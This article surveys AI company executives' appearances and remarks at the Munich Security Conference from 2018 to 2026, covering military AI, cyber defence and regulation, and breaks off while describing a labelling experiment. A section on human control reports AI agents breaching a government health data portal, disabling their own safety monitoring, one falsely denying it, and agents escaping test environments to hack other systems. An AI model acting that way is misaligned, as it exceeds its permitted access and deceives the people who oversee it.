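# AI company leaders at the Munich Security Conference, 2018–2026

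## The conference and the executives who spoke there

The Munich Security Conference (MSC) is a private meeting on international security policy, held every February in Munich. It brings together heads of government, ministers, generals, academics and business leaders, and much of it takes place at the Hotel Bayerischer Hof. Ewald-Heinrich von Kleist-Schmenzin, a veteran of the German resistance to Hitler, founded the conference in 1963 for about 60 people. It has no power to make binding decisions and ends without a communiqué. Participants come to give speeches that the world's press will report and to meet one another in private. A non-profit foundation set up in 2018 owns and oversees the company that runs the event, according to the Munich Security Conference's *MSC Foundation* (2021).

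Politicians and officials are the core participants. In its media analysis for 2025, the Munich Security Conference (2025) counted 56 heads of state and government, 57 foreign ministers, 32 defence ministers and 95 "leading CEOs" from all industries, as well as about 2,600 official bilateral meetings. The 2026 conference drew more than 1,000 participants from over 115 countries, TRT World reported in *Global leaders gather in Munich as 'bulldozer politics' stirs concern* (2026).

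Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, led a debate on AI in warfare on the opening day of the 2018 conference. She complained to Euronews, in *AI in conflict* (2018), that states had shown very little capacity to agree on rules for new technology. The Next Web's *Munich 2026* (2026) describes cyber risks and AI as having moved from the edge of the conference to its centre, though the 2018 debate shows that the change was less sudden than this suggests.

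### Main programme, side events and company broadcasts

An executive who "spoke in Munich" may have done so in quite different settings. The Munich Security Conference's *One Month to Go* (2025) divides the event into a main programme, official side events and public events. The conference chooses the sessions of the main programme, which take place in the two main halls, at town halls and in some roundtables. Partner organisations host the side events, which are breakfasts, dinners, panels and small closed discussions. There were more than 200 side events in 2025.

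An event's room is not a reliable sign of whether it belongs to the main programme or is a side event. Innovation Night, an evening on defence technology that the conference runs with the German armed forces' Cyber Innovation Hub, took place in Main Hall I in 2025, but the Munich Security Conference's *List of Selected Side Events* (2023) includes an earlier edition. Outside bodies can also host part of the main programme, as a US government commission did with a town hall on AI in 2020.

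Media companies also host events around the conference. GZERO Media, the political scientist Ian Bremmer's news outlet, produces a series of broadcasts and interviews called Global Stage in partnership with Microsoft. GZERO Media's *Join us live from the 2022 Munich Security Conference* (2022) advertised that year's broadcast as a live conversation by the two companies. In 2025 the news organisation Politico, an official media partner, opened its own venue for interviews and talks, the POLITICO Pub, which the Munich Security Conference introduced in *Two Weeks to Go* (2025).

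The difference affects how much challenge a speaker met. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, appeared on the main stage in 2020, the other guest was Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market. In the 2026 Global Stage broadcast, Smith sat on a panel that Microsoft's media partner, not the conference, had produced, and no regulator took part. The panel was still not a company advertisement, since GZERO Media's *Security in a fragmented world* (2026) lists David Sanger of the *New York Times* as moderator and the secretary general of NATO's Parliamentary Assembly among the guests.

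Two other meetings in Munich are easy to confuse with the MSC, but remarks made at them do not count as remarks at the MSC. The Munich Cyber Security Conference has its own programme, and its dates partly overlap with the MSC's. In 2025 it ran on 13 and 14 February, and the MSC ran from 14 to 16 February (Martin, Antoniuk and Temple-Raston, 2025, *Munich Cyber Security and Security Conferences 2025*). DLD Munich, a conference on technology, business and culture, meets in January, and DLD lists its 2026 dates as 15 to 17 January.

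### Who spoke, and in what role

The table covers 2018 to 2026. "Title unconfirmed" means that the year and speaker are known but the session is not, so it may or may not have been part of the main programme.

| Year | Speaker | Role at the time | Session | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Eric Schmidt | Adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company | Title unconfirmed | AI and conflict |
| 2020 | Eric Schmidt | Chairman, US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | "Townhall on Artificial Intelligence", main programme | AI |
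| 2020 | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder and chief executive, Facebook | "Learn Fast and Fix Things: Social Media and Democracy", main programme | Online content and elections |
| 2020 | Brad Smith | President and chief legal officer, Microsoft | "Corporate Responsibility to Protect: The Politics of Big Data", main programme | Data and company responsibility |
| 2020 | Kent Walker | Senior vice president for global affairs and chief legal officer, Google | Introduction to "To an Uncertain Degree: Climate Change and Security", main programme | Climate |
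| 2022 | Brad Smith | President, Microsoft | First comment on a main-stage panel | Erosion of democracy |
| 2022 | Eric Schmidt | Founder and chairman, Special Competitive Studies Project | Title unconfirmed | AI in defence |
| 2022 | Alex Karp | Chief executive, Palantir | Conversation, title unconfirmed | AI in defence |
| 2024 | Executives of the signatory companies | Various | Announcement of the AI Elections Accord, 16 February | Election deepfakes |
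| 2025 | Kent Walker | President of global affairs, Google and Alphabet | Title unconfirmed | AI and security |
| 2025 | Mike Gallagher | Head of defence, Palantir | Title unconfirmed | AI and defence |
| 2025 | Joel Kaplan | Chief global affairs officer, Meta | Title unconfirmed | Technology regulation |
| 2026 | Brad Smith | Vice chair and president, Microsoft | Global Stage broadcast, GZERO Media with Microsoft | Cyber deterrence and trust in technology |
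| 2026 | Brad Smith | Vice chair and president, Microsoft | Announcement of the Trusted Tech Alliance | Cross-border technology |
| 2026 | Kent Walker | President of global affairs, Google and Alphabet | Talk with a start-up founder, known from a Google post | AI in cyber defence |

The best-documented day is Saturday 15 February 2020. The Munich Security Conference's *Agenda* (2020) lists the AI town hall at 3:00 p.m., Zuckerberg at 4:00, Smith at 4:30 and Walker at 5:30. *Learn Fast and Fix Things* (2020), in the conference's media library, records Zuckerberg's half-hour conversation with the conference chairman, Wolfgang Ischinger. The conversation was about social media rather than AI. According to Dawn's *Treat us like something between a telco and a newspaper* (2020), Zuckerberg discussed how to regulate online content and how Facebook countered election interference. The conference's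 *Corporate Responsibility to Protect* (2020) shows that Smith and Breton spoke about data, with Marietje Schaake of the CyberPeace Institute as moderator. Walker introduced a panel on climate change.

Only one of the four sessions had AI in its title, and its lead speaker, Schmidt, was not a serving company executive but came on behalf of the US government's commission. The Munich Security Conference's *Townhall on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) names the commission as host, Kaljulaid as moderator and Fu Ying, a senior member of China's parliament, as the other speaker. The town hall competed for its audience with the German defence minister and then Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, who spoke in the main hall during the same hour.

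In 2018 Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was an adviser to its parent company. In 2020 he chaired a body that Congress had created to advise it and the president on AI and national security. By 2022 he led the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation he had founded. In the conference's own review of that year, Pauly and Carr introduce him as a former Google chief executive and pair him with Karp, as speakers who stressed what AI could do for defence and acknowledged the ethical questions. Only Schmidt's 2018 remarks can be read as the view of someone then working for an AI company, and as an adviser he did not set company policy.

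There is no known appearance by the leader of an AI company in 2019. The 2021 edition was a single day of online speeches, with Joe Biden, Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron and Boris Johnson among the speakers. Smith returned in 2022 and was listed to give the first comment on a main-stage panel about the erosion of democracy, again a subject wider than AI (Munich Security Conference, 2022). Google took part in 2023, but Walker's *Google returns to the Munich Security Conference* (2023) describes the company's themes without mentioning a session.

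### The missing laboratory heads

There is no sign that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ever spoke at the MSC. However, any of them could have spoken at a closed dinner or one of the hundreds of side events without leaving a public record.

Their companies did take part. OpenAI signed the 2024 Accord, and Anthropic was one of 16 companies in the Trusted Tech Alliance, a group with shared principles on security and data protection that launched at the 2026 conference, according to New Kerala's *Global Tech Giants Unite in Munich to Launch Trusted Tech Alliance*. But signing a joint statement is a much more limited way to participate than taking questions on stage, and it reveals little about what a company's leader thinks.

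No session has surfaced either for leaders of Mistral, the French AI developer, or Helsing, a German maker of military AI. Helsing's co-founder and co-chief executive, Gundbert Scherf, did speak at another Munich conference, which could be mistaken for the MSC. DLD's *Gundbert Scherf* lists him for DLD in 2024. A Helsing leader may still have appeared at the MSC, especially at a side event.

The table lists 14 appearances by seven people, most of whom were not researchers and none of whom was directing AI research at the time. Smith, Walker and Kaplan, who work in policy, law and government relations, made eight of the 14. Zuckerberg and Karp ran their companies, and Gallagher, a former member of the US Congress, worked on Palantir's defence business. Schmidt trained as a computer scientist but did not attend as the head of a laboratory.

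That is to be expected at a conference full of ministers, and it does not necessarily make the statements less accurate. But a president of global affairs is a more authoritative source on what a company wants from governments than on how its models behave or how fast they will improve.

### Money, boards and product launches

The conference's budget grew from less than €1 million of public money in 2008 to about €10 million in 2022, most of it from companies. According to the Munich Security Conference's *Partners and Sponsors* page, no supporter may give more than 8 percent of the total, which would be €800,000 a year on a budget of €10 million. Several technology companies could still each stay under the limit and together supply a large share. The page thanks the German and Bavarian governments by name but no companies. Readers have to look for individual partners in the annual reports,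 and Ischinger's foreword to the conference's *Annual Report 2019* points to such a list. It is therefore unclear here how much the AI companies in the table paid, if anything.

Some executives are also tied to the conference through its Security Innovation Board, set up in 2021 to connect technology companies with defence policy. Its co-chair in 2024 was Christian Bruch, chief executive of Siemens Energy (Munich Security Conference, *MSC Innovation Night 2024*, 2024). *MSC Innovation Night 2023* (Munich Security Conference, 2023) lists Kaljulaid as a member, and a 2024 participant list at Policy Commons adds the chief technology officer of the arms maker Lockheed Martin. A seat for Google's Walker is unconfirmed. *Technology* (Munich Security Conference) describes the board's purpose without naming members, and Walker's posts about the 2023 and 2026 conferences don't mention a seat.

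Google has also timed announcements to the event. Its *Working together to address AI risks and opportunities at MSC*, written for the 2024 conference, announced an AI Cyber Defense Initiative with $2 million for research, a programme for start-ups and a free tool for identifying file types. Walker's *Resilience in the AI era* (2026) named the German armed forces, the British and Australian defence ministries and the US Department of War among the partners that use Google's technology. Ministers and officers from such institutions are the conference's core audience, so for a company that sells to them, Munich is both a policy forum and a place to meet customers, and the two roles are hard to separate.

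Some of this contact happens outside the public sessions. *Judith Collins Attendance at Munich Security Conference* (2026), a set of documents that New Zealand released after a request for official information, includes a briefing for a planned "industry meeting" with Palantir. The briefing profiles the company's international president, Laurence Lee, a former senior official in Britain's defence ministry.

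### What the recordings cover

The public record of the main programme is good. The 2020 agenda marks nearly every session as either on video or off the record, and it lists video for the AI town hall, the Zuckerberg and Smith conversations, and the climate panel that Walker introduced. But two relevant sessions, the cyber security roundtable and the town hall on the future of disinformation, were off the record. The Munich Security Conference's *Press Information* (2025) offered a live stream of the entire main programme, which can only have meant the open sessions, because the conference had also scheduled closed-door talks on the Middle East.

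Coverage is much less complete beyond the main stages. The Munich Security Conference's *MSC 2025 Marketplace* (2025) collects recordings of other events, but the conference's *Side Events at the MSC 2025* (2025) lists only a selection, so an executive's absence from that list is little evidence that they did not speak at a side event.

Company posts are the weakest evidence of what executives did at the conference. Smith's 2026 broadcast had a moderator and a named panel and is on video, and GZERO Media's *Munich Security Conference* has a separate item on Smith's announcement of the Trusted Tech Alliance. For Walker's activities at the same conference, the source is Walker's own post. In it, Walker describes a talk with Ksenia Iliuk, co-founder of the Ukrainian start-up LetsData, about using AI to detect information operations. Walker also reports meeting policymakers to discuss cyber threats,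 but doesn't name them or say how they replied.

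## What executives said about AI risk and military AI

In February 2018 Eric Schmidt, then an adviser to Google's parent company Alphabet, told an MSC session on technology and democracy that "movie-inspired death scenarios" involving AI were "one to two decades away". He said people should worry about them, but "in a while". A questioner asked whether the makers of a technology designed to surpass human intelligence could stay in control of it. Schmidt said humans would remain in charge of AI "for the rest of time". According to Defense News, which reported the exchange, he also warned that AI made serious errors and should not be used in life-critical decisions. He said it could advise people, but he "wouldn't put it in charge of command and control", the military term for directing forces.

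Schmidt probably meant that no film-style disaster would happen before 2028, though read literally, his forecast places such disasters between 2028 and 2038. It is too early to judge the forecast on either reading. His promise of permanent human control is harder to assess, because predicting that a disaster is two decades away is different from predicting that it will never come, and the reported remarks contain no argument for the promise. His warning about errors is more useful, because he gave a reason for it and a defence ministry could act on it.

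He did not want Western countries to hold back from AI altogether. He said China had a national programme to train hundreds of thousands of engineers, while the United States and Europe had no comparable doctrine and needed one. Rose Gottemoeller, NATO's deputy secretary general, said at the same conference that member states were worried about the speed of AI and cyber technology. She thought a NATO advanced research agency modelled on the Pentagon's DARPA was generally a good idea.

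### The robot Sophia and the call for a ban

The 2018 conference also held a public event on AI and modern conflict. A humanoid robot called Sophia opened it with scripted answers to questions fixed in advance. The event probably took place on 15 February, the date on the conference's photograph. Müller's *Is influence of artificial intelligence on modern security far greater than we* also places it on the eve of the conference, although Euronews dated it to Friday 16 February, the opening day.

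On the panel, Mary Wareham represented the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, backed a binding ban and warned of "swarms of robots attacking a country". Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, the head of Germany's cyber command, said Germany had "no intention of procuring" fully autonomous weapons.

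Some commentators took Leinhos's remark as German support for a ban. The Campaign declined to add Germany to its list of 22 supporting countries. It argued that a state can have no plans to buy such weapons without agreeing to outlaw them, and that nobody knew how much human control Germany thought a weapon needed. Asked about a ban in a separate session, Schmidt repeated his point about errors and did not endorse binding rules.

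Müller, a researcher at an organisation that belongs to the Campaign, set out the case for a ban after the event. Some of her arguments resemble Schmidt's warning. She said current AI could not tell soldiers from civilians as the laws of war require, and an autonomous weapon would not question a falsified GPS position as a human operator might. Better engineering could in principle fix those problems. Her other arguments, which Schmidt's warning does not cover, concern weapons that work as intended. She argued that a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, that weapons that react faster than people can decide may escalate a crisis before anyone can stop it, and that cheap, mass-produced weapons would reach warlords and terrorists.

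### Schmidt and Fu Ying in 2020

Schmidt returned in 2020 as chairman of a US government commission, for a town hall with the Chinese legislator Fu Ying. The fullest account is *CHINA AND THE US SHOULD JOIN HANDS IN AI GOVERNANCE* (2020), from CISS, the Tsinghua University institute that Fu chaired. It paraphrases both speakers' arguments.

By that account, Schmidt again set aside the *Terminator* scenario, this time because existing technology could not make a machine self-aware. That reason is weak, because software can act against its owner's wishes without being self-aware. Schmidt worried more about the harm that AI's errors could do in the present. When an audience member asked whether Chinese and Western values would lead to different uses of AI, Fu replied that ordinary people in both places shared basic values, including peace and privacy, though they might describe them differently.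 Schmidt answered that effective human control was important for protecting human values, because biased data could lead AI to violate them.

Most of the discussion concerned jobs and privacy, but John Allen, president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, brought up war. He said that AI could make armed forces more efficient, reduce casualties and help commanders make decisions, but that keeping effective human control would be difficult. The day before, Allen and Fu had led teams of US and Chinese scholars in a separate dialogue on AI and security in Munich, according to CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020). Everyone who raised human control at the town hall supported it, but CISS does not report that anyone defined it.

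### Palantir, Helsing and the case for arming democracies

Palantir, a US maker of data-analysis software, and Helsing argue that democracies run a greater danger if they go without military AI. Very little of what their leaders said in Munich to support that argument is on the public record. The conference's own review briefly mentions the 2022 appearance by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, but little else documents it. *In conversation with Alex Karp, CEO Palantir* (Beckmann, 2022) gives a fuller account of another conversation in Munich during that visit, about a data platform for the semiconductor industry.

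Karp made his argument for military AI outside Munich. In March 2022, on the 15th day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he published an open letter "in defence of Europe" that called for a digital response (discussed by Verfassungsblog the following month). In February 2023 he spoke in The Hague at REAIM, a summit on responsible military AI (Semafor, 2023). According to AI Business' *Palantir CEO*, he said there that Russia was at a "massive disadvantage" in Ukraine because it lacked AI, and that armed forces without advanced targeting software were at a handicap. According to Gizmodo, he added that Ukraine's use of AI to identify targets had taken the subject out of "highly erudite ethics discussion", and that China and Russia had fully understood the lesson. But he agreed that there should be more transparency about the data that AI weapons use.

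Karp said more bluntly at AIPCon, Palantir's customer conference, in March 2026 that anyone who expected the company not to support soldiers in battle had "got the wrong company". He added that once a war had begun, Palantir was not interested in debating how it supported them. According to heise's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain*, he also told CNBC that his "general bias on AI is it is dangerous". He was talking about jobs and political power in Western societies, not about weapons.

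Helsing describes its purpose in similar terms. Its founders believed that software, and AI in particular, would be "the key capability to keep liberal democracies from harm", according to the World Economic Forum's *Helsing*. The only known Helsing remark in Munich is from Ned Baker, its managing director for the UK and Ukraine, on 13 February 2025. He spoke the day before the MSC began, at a forum on arms manufacturing that the conference hosted with the US Defense Innovation Unit, according to the Munich Security Conference's *The Future of Defense Manufacturing & Innovation*. Baker said that most of Helsing's products for land warfare go to Ukraine to be used and repeatedly improved, and argued that a product that fails there will probably fail everywhere else, according to Resilience Media's *Dispatches from Munich* (2025).

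In 2018, Schmidt treated errors as a reason to keep AI out of command until it improved. Baker, by contrast, treats the battlefield as the place where products improve, and Karp thinks an army that waits will lose to one that doesn't. Their argument has some force if an enemy already uses the technology, as Ukraine's does. It is a weaker answer to Müller, who feared a race that every side would feel bound to join. Testing in Ukraine also mainly shows whether a weapon hits enemy equipment at the front, so it is poor evidence of how the same software would perform in a much faster war, in a city full of civilians.

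### AI in cyberattack and defence

Google's Kent Walker and Microsoft's Brad Smith spoke in 2026 about a different kind of conflict, in which AI is already used routinely. Walker wrote in a post about that year's conference that "defenders who use AI gain an advantage". His example was LetsData, a start-up that looks for information operations, which are organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. The company once had to train a separate model for every language, platform and type of content. With newer AI, it can scan millions of posts and articles far more cheaply.

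But in the same post, Walker also reported that Google's threat researchers had found attackers using AI to automate everything from reconnaissance to very realistic phishing messages, and had identified defence and aerospace companies as targets. He called for shared infrastructure, faster government procurement and fewer barriers between agencies. Google sells much of that infrastructure. Its military partners include NATO's joint analysis and training centre and several national forces. They use products such as Google's "air-gapped" cloud, which runs without a connection to the public internet.

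Smith was gloomier, saying in the broadcast Microsoft's media partner produced at the conference that AI was speeding up both attack and defence. He said ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's data and demand payment, now used AI-enhanced infrastructure, and joining in took less skill. GZERO Media (2026) summarises his complaint that responses had often been "too timid". He wanted governments to identify attackers more firmly and impose consequences on them. Benedetta Berti of NATO's Parliamentary Assembly put more weight on resilience, with shared intelligence and hardened infrastructure making attacks less likely to succeed.

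Walker and Smith could both be right. AI can help every defender who adopts it while total damage still rises, because many hospitals and town councils won't adopt it and attackers can target those. Settling the question would require measuring how often attacks succeeded before and after both sides adopted AI. Threat reports seldom include such a measure because they describe only the operations a company noticed.

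In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments appeared to attract little attention. So AI made the material easier to produce, but the material's effect varied widely. That fits Smith's claim that both sides are moving faster. Walker's claim that defenders have an advantage may be true of LetsData and similar firms, but nobody has shown it for cyber conflict as a whole.

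### Have humans stayed in control?

Incidents in 2026 have cast doubt on Schmidt's promise that humans would always be in charge. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In two later cases agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence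 but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

These cases fell short of film-style disasters. OpenAI still owned the systems and was able to investigate them and publish its findings. But nobody was in charge of what the agents were doing at the time, and the people affected in the Medicare case did not know for months. The incidents also count against the reasoning attributed to Schmidt in 2020, because they can be explained without supposing that the agents were self-aware.

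In military AI, the change has come from governments, which have loosened their definition of human control. In 2020 the German government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the armed forces' new AI policy distinguishes human control from human interaction. The defence ministry gave two examples. Once a person has released them, a ship's defences could engage incoming missiles, drones or attack boats on their own. Suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers could also go ahead without further human action. A spokeswoman said that humans still decide whether to use military force, but did not say which steps of an attack a person has to decide.

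Leinhos's 2018 statement may therefore still be accurate if "fully autonomous" means a weapon that no human ever released. The Campaign was right to ask what Germany meant by the term. Eckert adds that in some recent US strikes on Iran and Israeli strikes on Gaza, people were involved only in ordering the attack, while software selected the targets and carried it out.

### Maven, Minab and Clarity

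The Iran war is also the hardest test so far of whether AI is reliable enough for targeting. The US system is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find vehicles and people in drone footage. Analysts once moved information by hand between eight or nine systems, but Palantir's current version of Maven combines sensor feeds, data and algorithms in a single interface. It covers everything from recognising an object to directing fire at it, heise reported. Palantir says NATO first bought the system in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026).

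Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of at least one target every 87 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so the average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on a given target, but it does indicate how much checking there was to do.

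One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir responded that there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

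Even if Palantir is right about that, the strike could still count against AI targeting. Software that works as designed will pass on an outdated record of a building, and will do so faster than the analysts it replaced. If the reports of ignored warnings are correct, the case also raises doubts about relying on human review, as Müller does. She expected a human operator to notice when something was wrong, but in Minab somebody apparently did notice and the strike still went ahead. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can say how much blame belongs to the data, the software or the officers.

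Karp's remarks at AIPCon, made within weeks of the start of the war, don't help decide that question. He said that every operation that killed the enemy with few innocent deaths had involved software, and that Palantir was "in every single one of those fights". heise found no independently verifiable evidence for the success figures presented at the event. Even if Karp is right, his claim covers only the successes, and the software's presence in those proves little if the failures involved it too.

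Helsing launched Clarity, a rival to Maven, on 11 November 2026 to address the reliability problem. The platform runs hundreds of AI agents over sensor data, satellite images and written reports. It proposes a target only if independent sources match, the software rates the finding as highly certain and a person has confirmed it. According to *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the operator reviews the evidence, selects each target and authorises every transfer of information to a weapon, and the system records each decision and who made it.

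On paper, this meets one of Müller's objections, that no one can answer for a decision no one understands. EconoTimes reports that the software links each assessment to its source evidence, so an operator could see why it proposed a target. The requirement for independent sources offers limited protection, because two sources can both be out of date. A name in a log identifies who approved a strike but doesn't show that they had time to think. The number of targets is already large. Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2025 that its DELTA system supported the targeting of more than 2,000 enemy assets a day. Clarity has no comparable record to judge, and everything known about its safeguards comes from Helsing, which has named no military customer and given no date for its entry into service.

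### The UN weapons talks

Rasmussen asked for a binding treaty in 2018. UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

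News agencies disagreed on whether this was progress. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, presented it as a way towards an international agreement, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the effort as having "run aground". More countries support binding rules than the 22 on the Campaign's 2018 list, although that list counted only states that wanted a complete ban. Eckert reported that Germany has used the negotiations to argue that a weapon does not need a person's permanent, direct control. If the experts produce a binding text and the United States does not join, the text will not apply to the American forces that use Maven.

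## What executives said about regulation

At the 2020 conference, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called for regulation and said that rules for online content should fall "somewhere in between" those for newspapers, which are responsible for what they print, and those for phone companies, which aren't responsible for what callers say. He did not say how strict the rules should be, SiliconANGLE (2020) noted. Silicon Republic's *Zuckerberg denies call for regulations is 'passing off responsibility'* (2020) lists four areas where he said more rules were needed: elections, harmful content, privacy, and data portability (a user's ability to take personal data to another service).

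Manfred Weber, who led the centre-right group in the European Parliament, had asked for something more specific in a letter to Zuckerberg the day before the speech. The two met on the day itself. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Zuckerberg's Trip to Europe*, the letter said it was "high time" for Facebook to be more open about how its algorithm was designed and how it triggered extreme engagement. Zuckerberg's comparison didn't account for the algorithm's role. Facebook's software ranks what each user sees, whereas a phone company doesn't choose which calls its customers hear.

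By 2025 the executives' tone had changed. Speakers from Palantir, Meta and Google all came with objections to European rules, proposed or existing.

### European rules and the technology race

On the first day of the 2025 conference, Palantir's head of defence, Mike Gallagher, said Europe could no longer count on the size of its market to set the pace of economic development. He said Europe lacked innovation in AI and software and that "the days of genuflecting to Brussels" were over. He also said the EU's approach to regulation could make it lose a "cold war" for technological leadership, as Ermert reported in *MSC 2025*.

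Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU commissioner for start-ups, research and innovation, disagreed. She said the EU had 5 percent of the world's population but 25 percent of its researchers, and that Europe granted more patents and had more start-ups than the United States. She conceded that many of those start-ups leave for the US because they can develop better there. She wanted a path between too much regulation and none.

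Her figures don't really rebut Gallagher's point about AI and software, because they cover research and business in general. A lead in chemistry patents is little help to a country that has to buy its AI abroad. But in Ermert's report, Gallagher gave no evidence that rules had caused the weakness. Start-ups may leave because investors and customers are elsewhere. The director-general of DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, complained about fragmentation and spending in *Tech Sovereignty Package can strengthen Europe but must encourage investment more* (2026), saying that winning the technology race required more focus on European demand and procurement, and a large market where companies could grow.

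Defence is an odd basis for criticising the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act is therefore unlikely to be the reason Europe has not produced a rival to Palantir's military software.

Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, accepted part of the criticism in a panel discussion on AI. She argued that without regulation, a society would be overrun by the technology of potentially malicious actors, and that without its own experiments, it would depend on others. She wanted the EU to already be working on "version 1.2 of the AI Act" and to throw out whatever had not worked.

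The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. By proposing the delay, the Commission conceded that the original timetable was too tight, which gives the critics some support.

The European Commission gained new powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots and agents), restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). In December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed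 that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, so it is not yet clear how useful the new powers will be.

### Open-source AI and the appeal to Trump

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, spoke on a 2025 panel about European competitiveness with Luxembourg's prime minister Luc Frieden, German Green politician Franziska Brantner, and Weber, who had pressed Zuckerberg five years earlier. According to Meta's *Joel Kaplan at the Munich Security Conference*, he discussed the social and economic value of open-source AI models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. He said it was vital for the US and the EU to foster open-source AI together, and important for Western nations to win the global AI race.

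Meta's short account leaves out the remarks that made the news. Kaplan also told the conference that a company facing discriminatory treatment from a government should raise it with its home government, and added, "I think we will do that with President Trump". Hetzner (2025), in *Zuckerberg's new policy chief warns EU Meta will run to Trump*, put the EU's fines against Meta for breaches of privacy and antitrust rules at more than $3 billion. The headline slightly overstates Kaplan's position, because he was speaking only of discriminatory treatment. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Is Ready to Bring Trump Into Play* (2025), he leaves it to the Trump administration to judge whether a fine is unfair. Meta would still decide when to complain, however, and the administration had already promised to defend American companies.

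The EU replied outside the conference. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said the Commission would discuss "anything" to avoid a trade war. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told Reuters that this did not include changing Europe's laws and that the EU would not "transact on democracy and values" (Fortune, 2025).

Amba Kak, a director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, urged European regulators not to give in to the pressure. According to Ermert, Kak said that a handful of platforms had dominated for a decade and that Europe should not simply accept the same companies controlling AI too. She also criticised the Trump administration for treating regulation as a dirty word, and called it dangerous to assume that any restriction on US technology companies helps China in the race for technological leadership.

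In principle, open-source AI partly addresses Kak's worry about concentration. If a European hospital can run a model on its own computers, the company that made the model can't raise the price or switch it off. But that company still decides whether to release the next version, and few others can afford to train one. Openness can also make it harder to win a race, because a Chinese laboratory can download an open American model as easily as a German one can. Once a model is released, its maker can't stop users from removing its safeguards.

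Governments and companies were still arguing about this in 2026. In July, more than 40 technology companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence, and they opposed calls to restrict access to open models, according to *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses* (Chen, 2026). Kaplan had in mind a joint American and European project, but the Commission adopted its Open Source Strategy in June as part of a package to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers.

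### Do labels on AI content backfire?

In the 2025 discussion, Plattner proposed that bots should not have accounts, that platforms should label AI-generated content, and that people should be able to cryptographically sign what they publish. A cryptographic signature is a code attached to a file that lets anyone check who signed the file and whether it has been altered since. She said this was technically "peanuts", though the technology companies would have to cooperate. She also suggested marking paid content and separating private opinions from company statements.

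Google's Kent Walker, whom Ermert identifies as a member of the conference's Security Innovation Board, objected. He said regulators should check the effects of such proposals in advance, because studies had shown that people who see AI labels automatically believe unlabeled content.

Psychologists first found the implied truth effect with warnings on false news. If a platform marks some stories as false, readers may assume that it has checked the others and found them true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that the effect persists even after participants are given an explanation of the labelling policy. An AI label, however, describes how someone made an image, not whether the claim beside it is true, so the effect carries over only if people misread "AI-generated" as "false".

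An experiment two months after Walker spoke suggests that they do. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people, about half from the US and half from the EU. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made ones. In each set, six posts made true claims and six made false ones. One group of participants saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI image. For the last group, the researchers deliberately mislabeled a third of the images. Participants then said whether they believed each claim.

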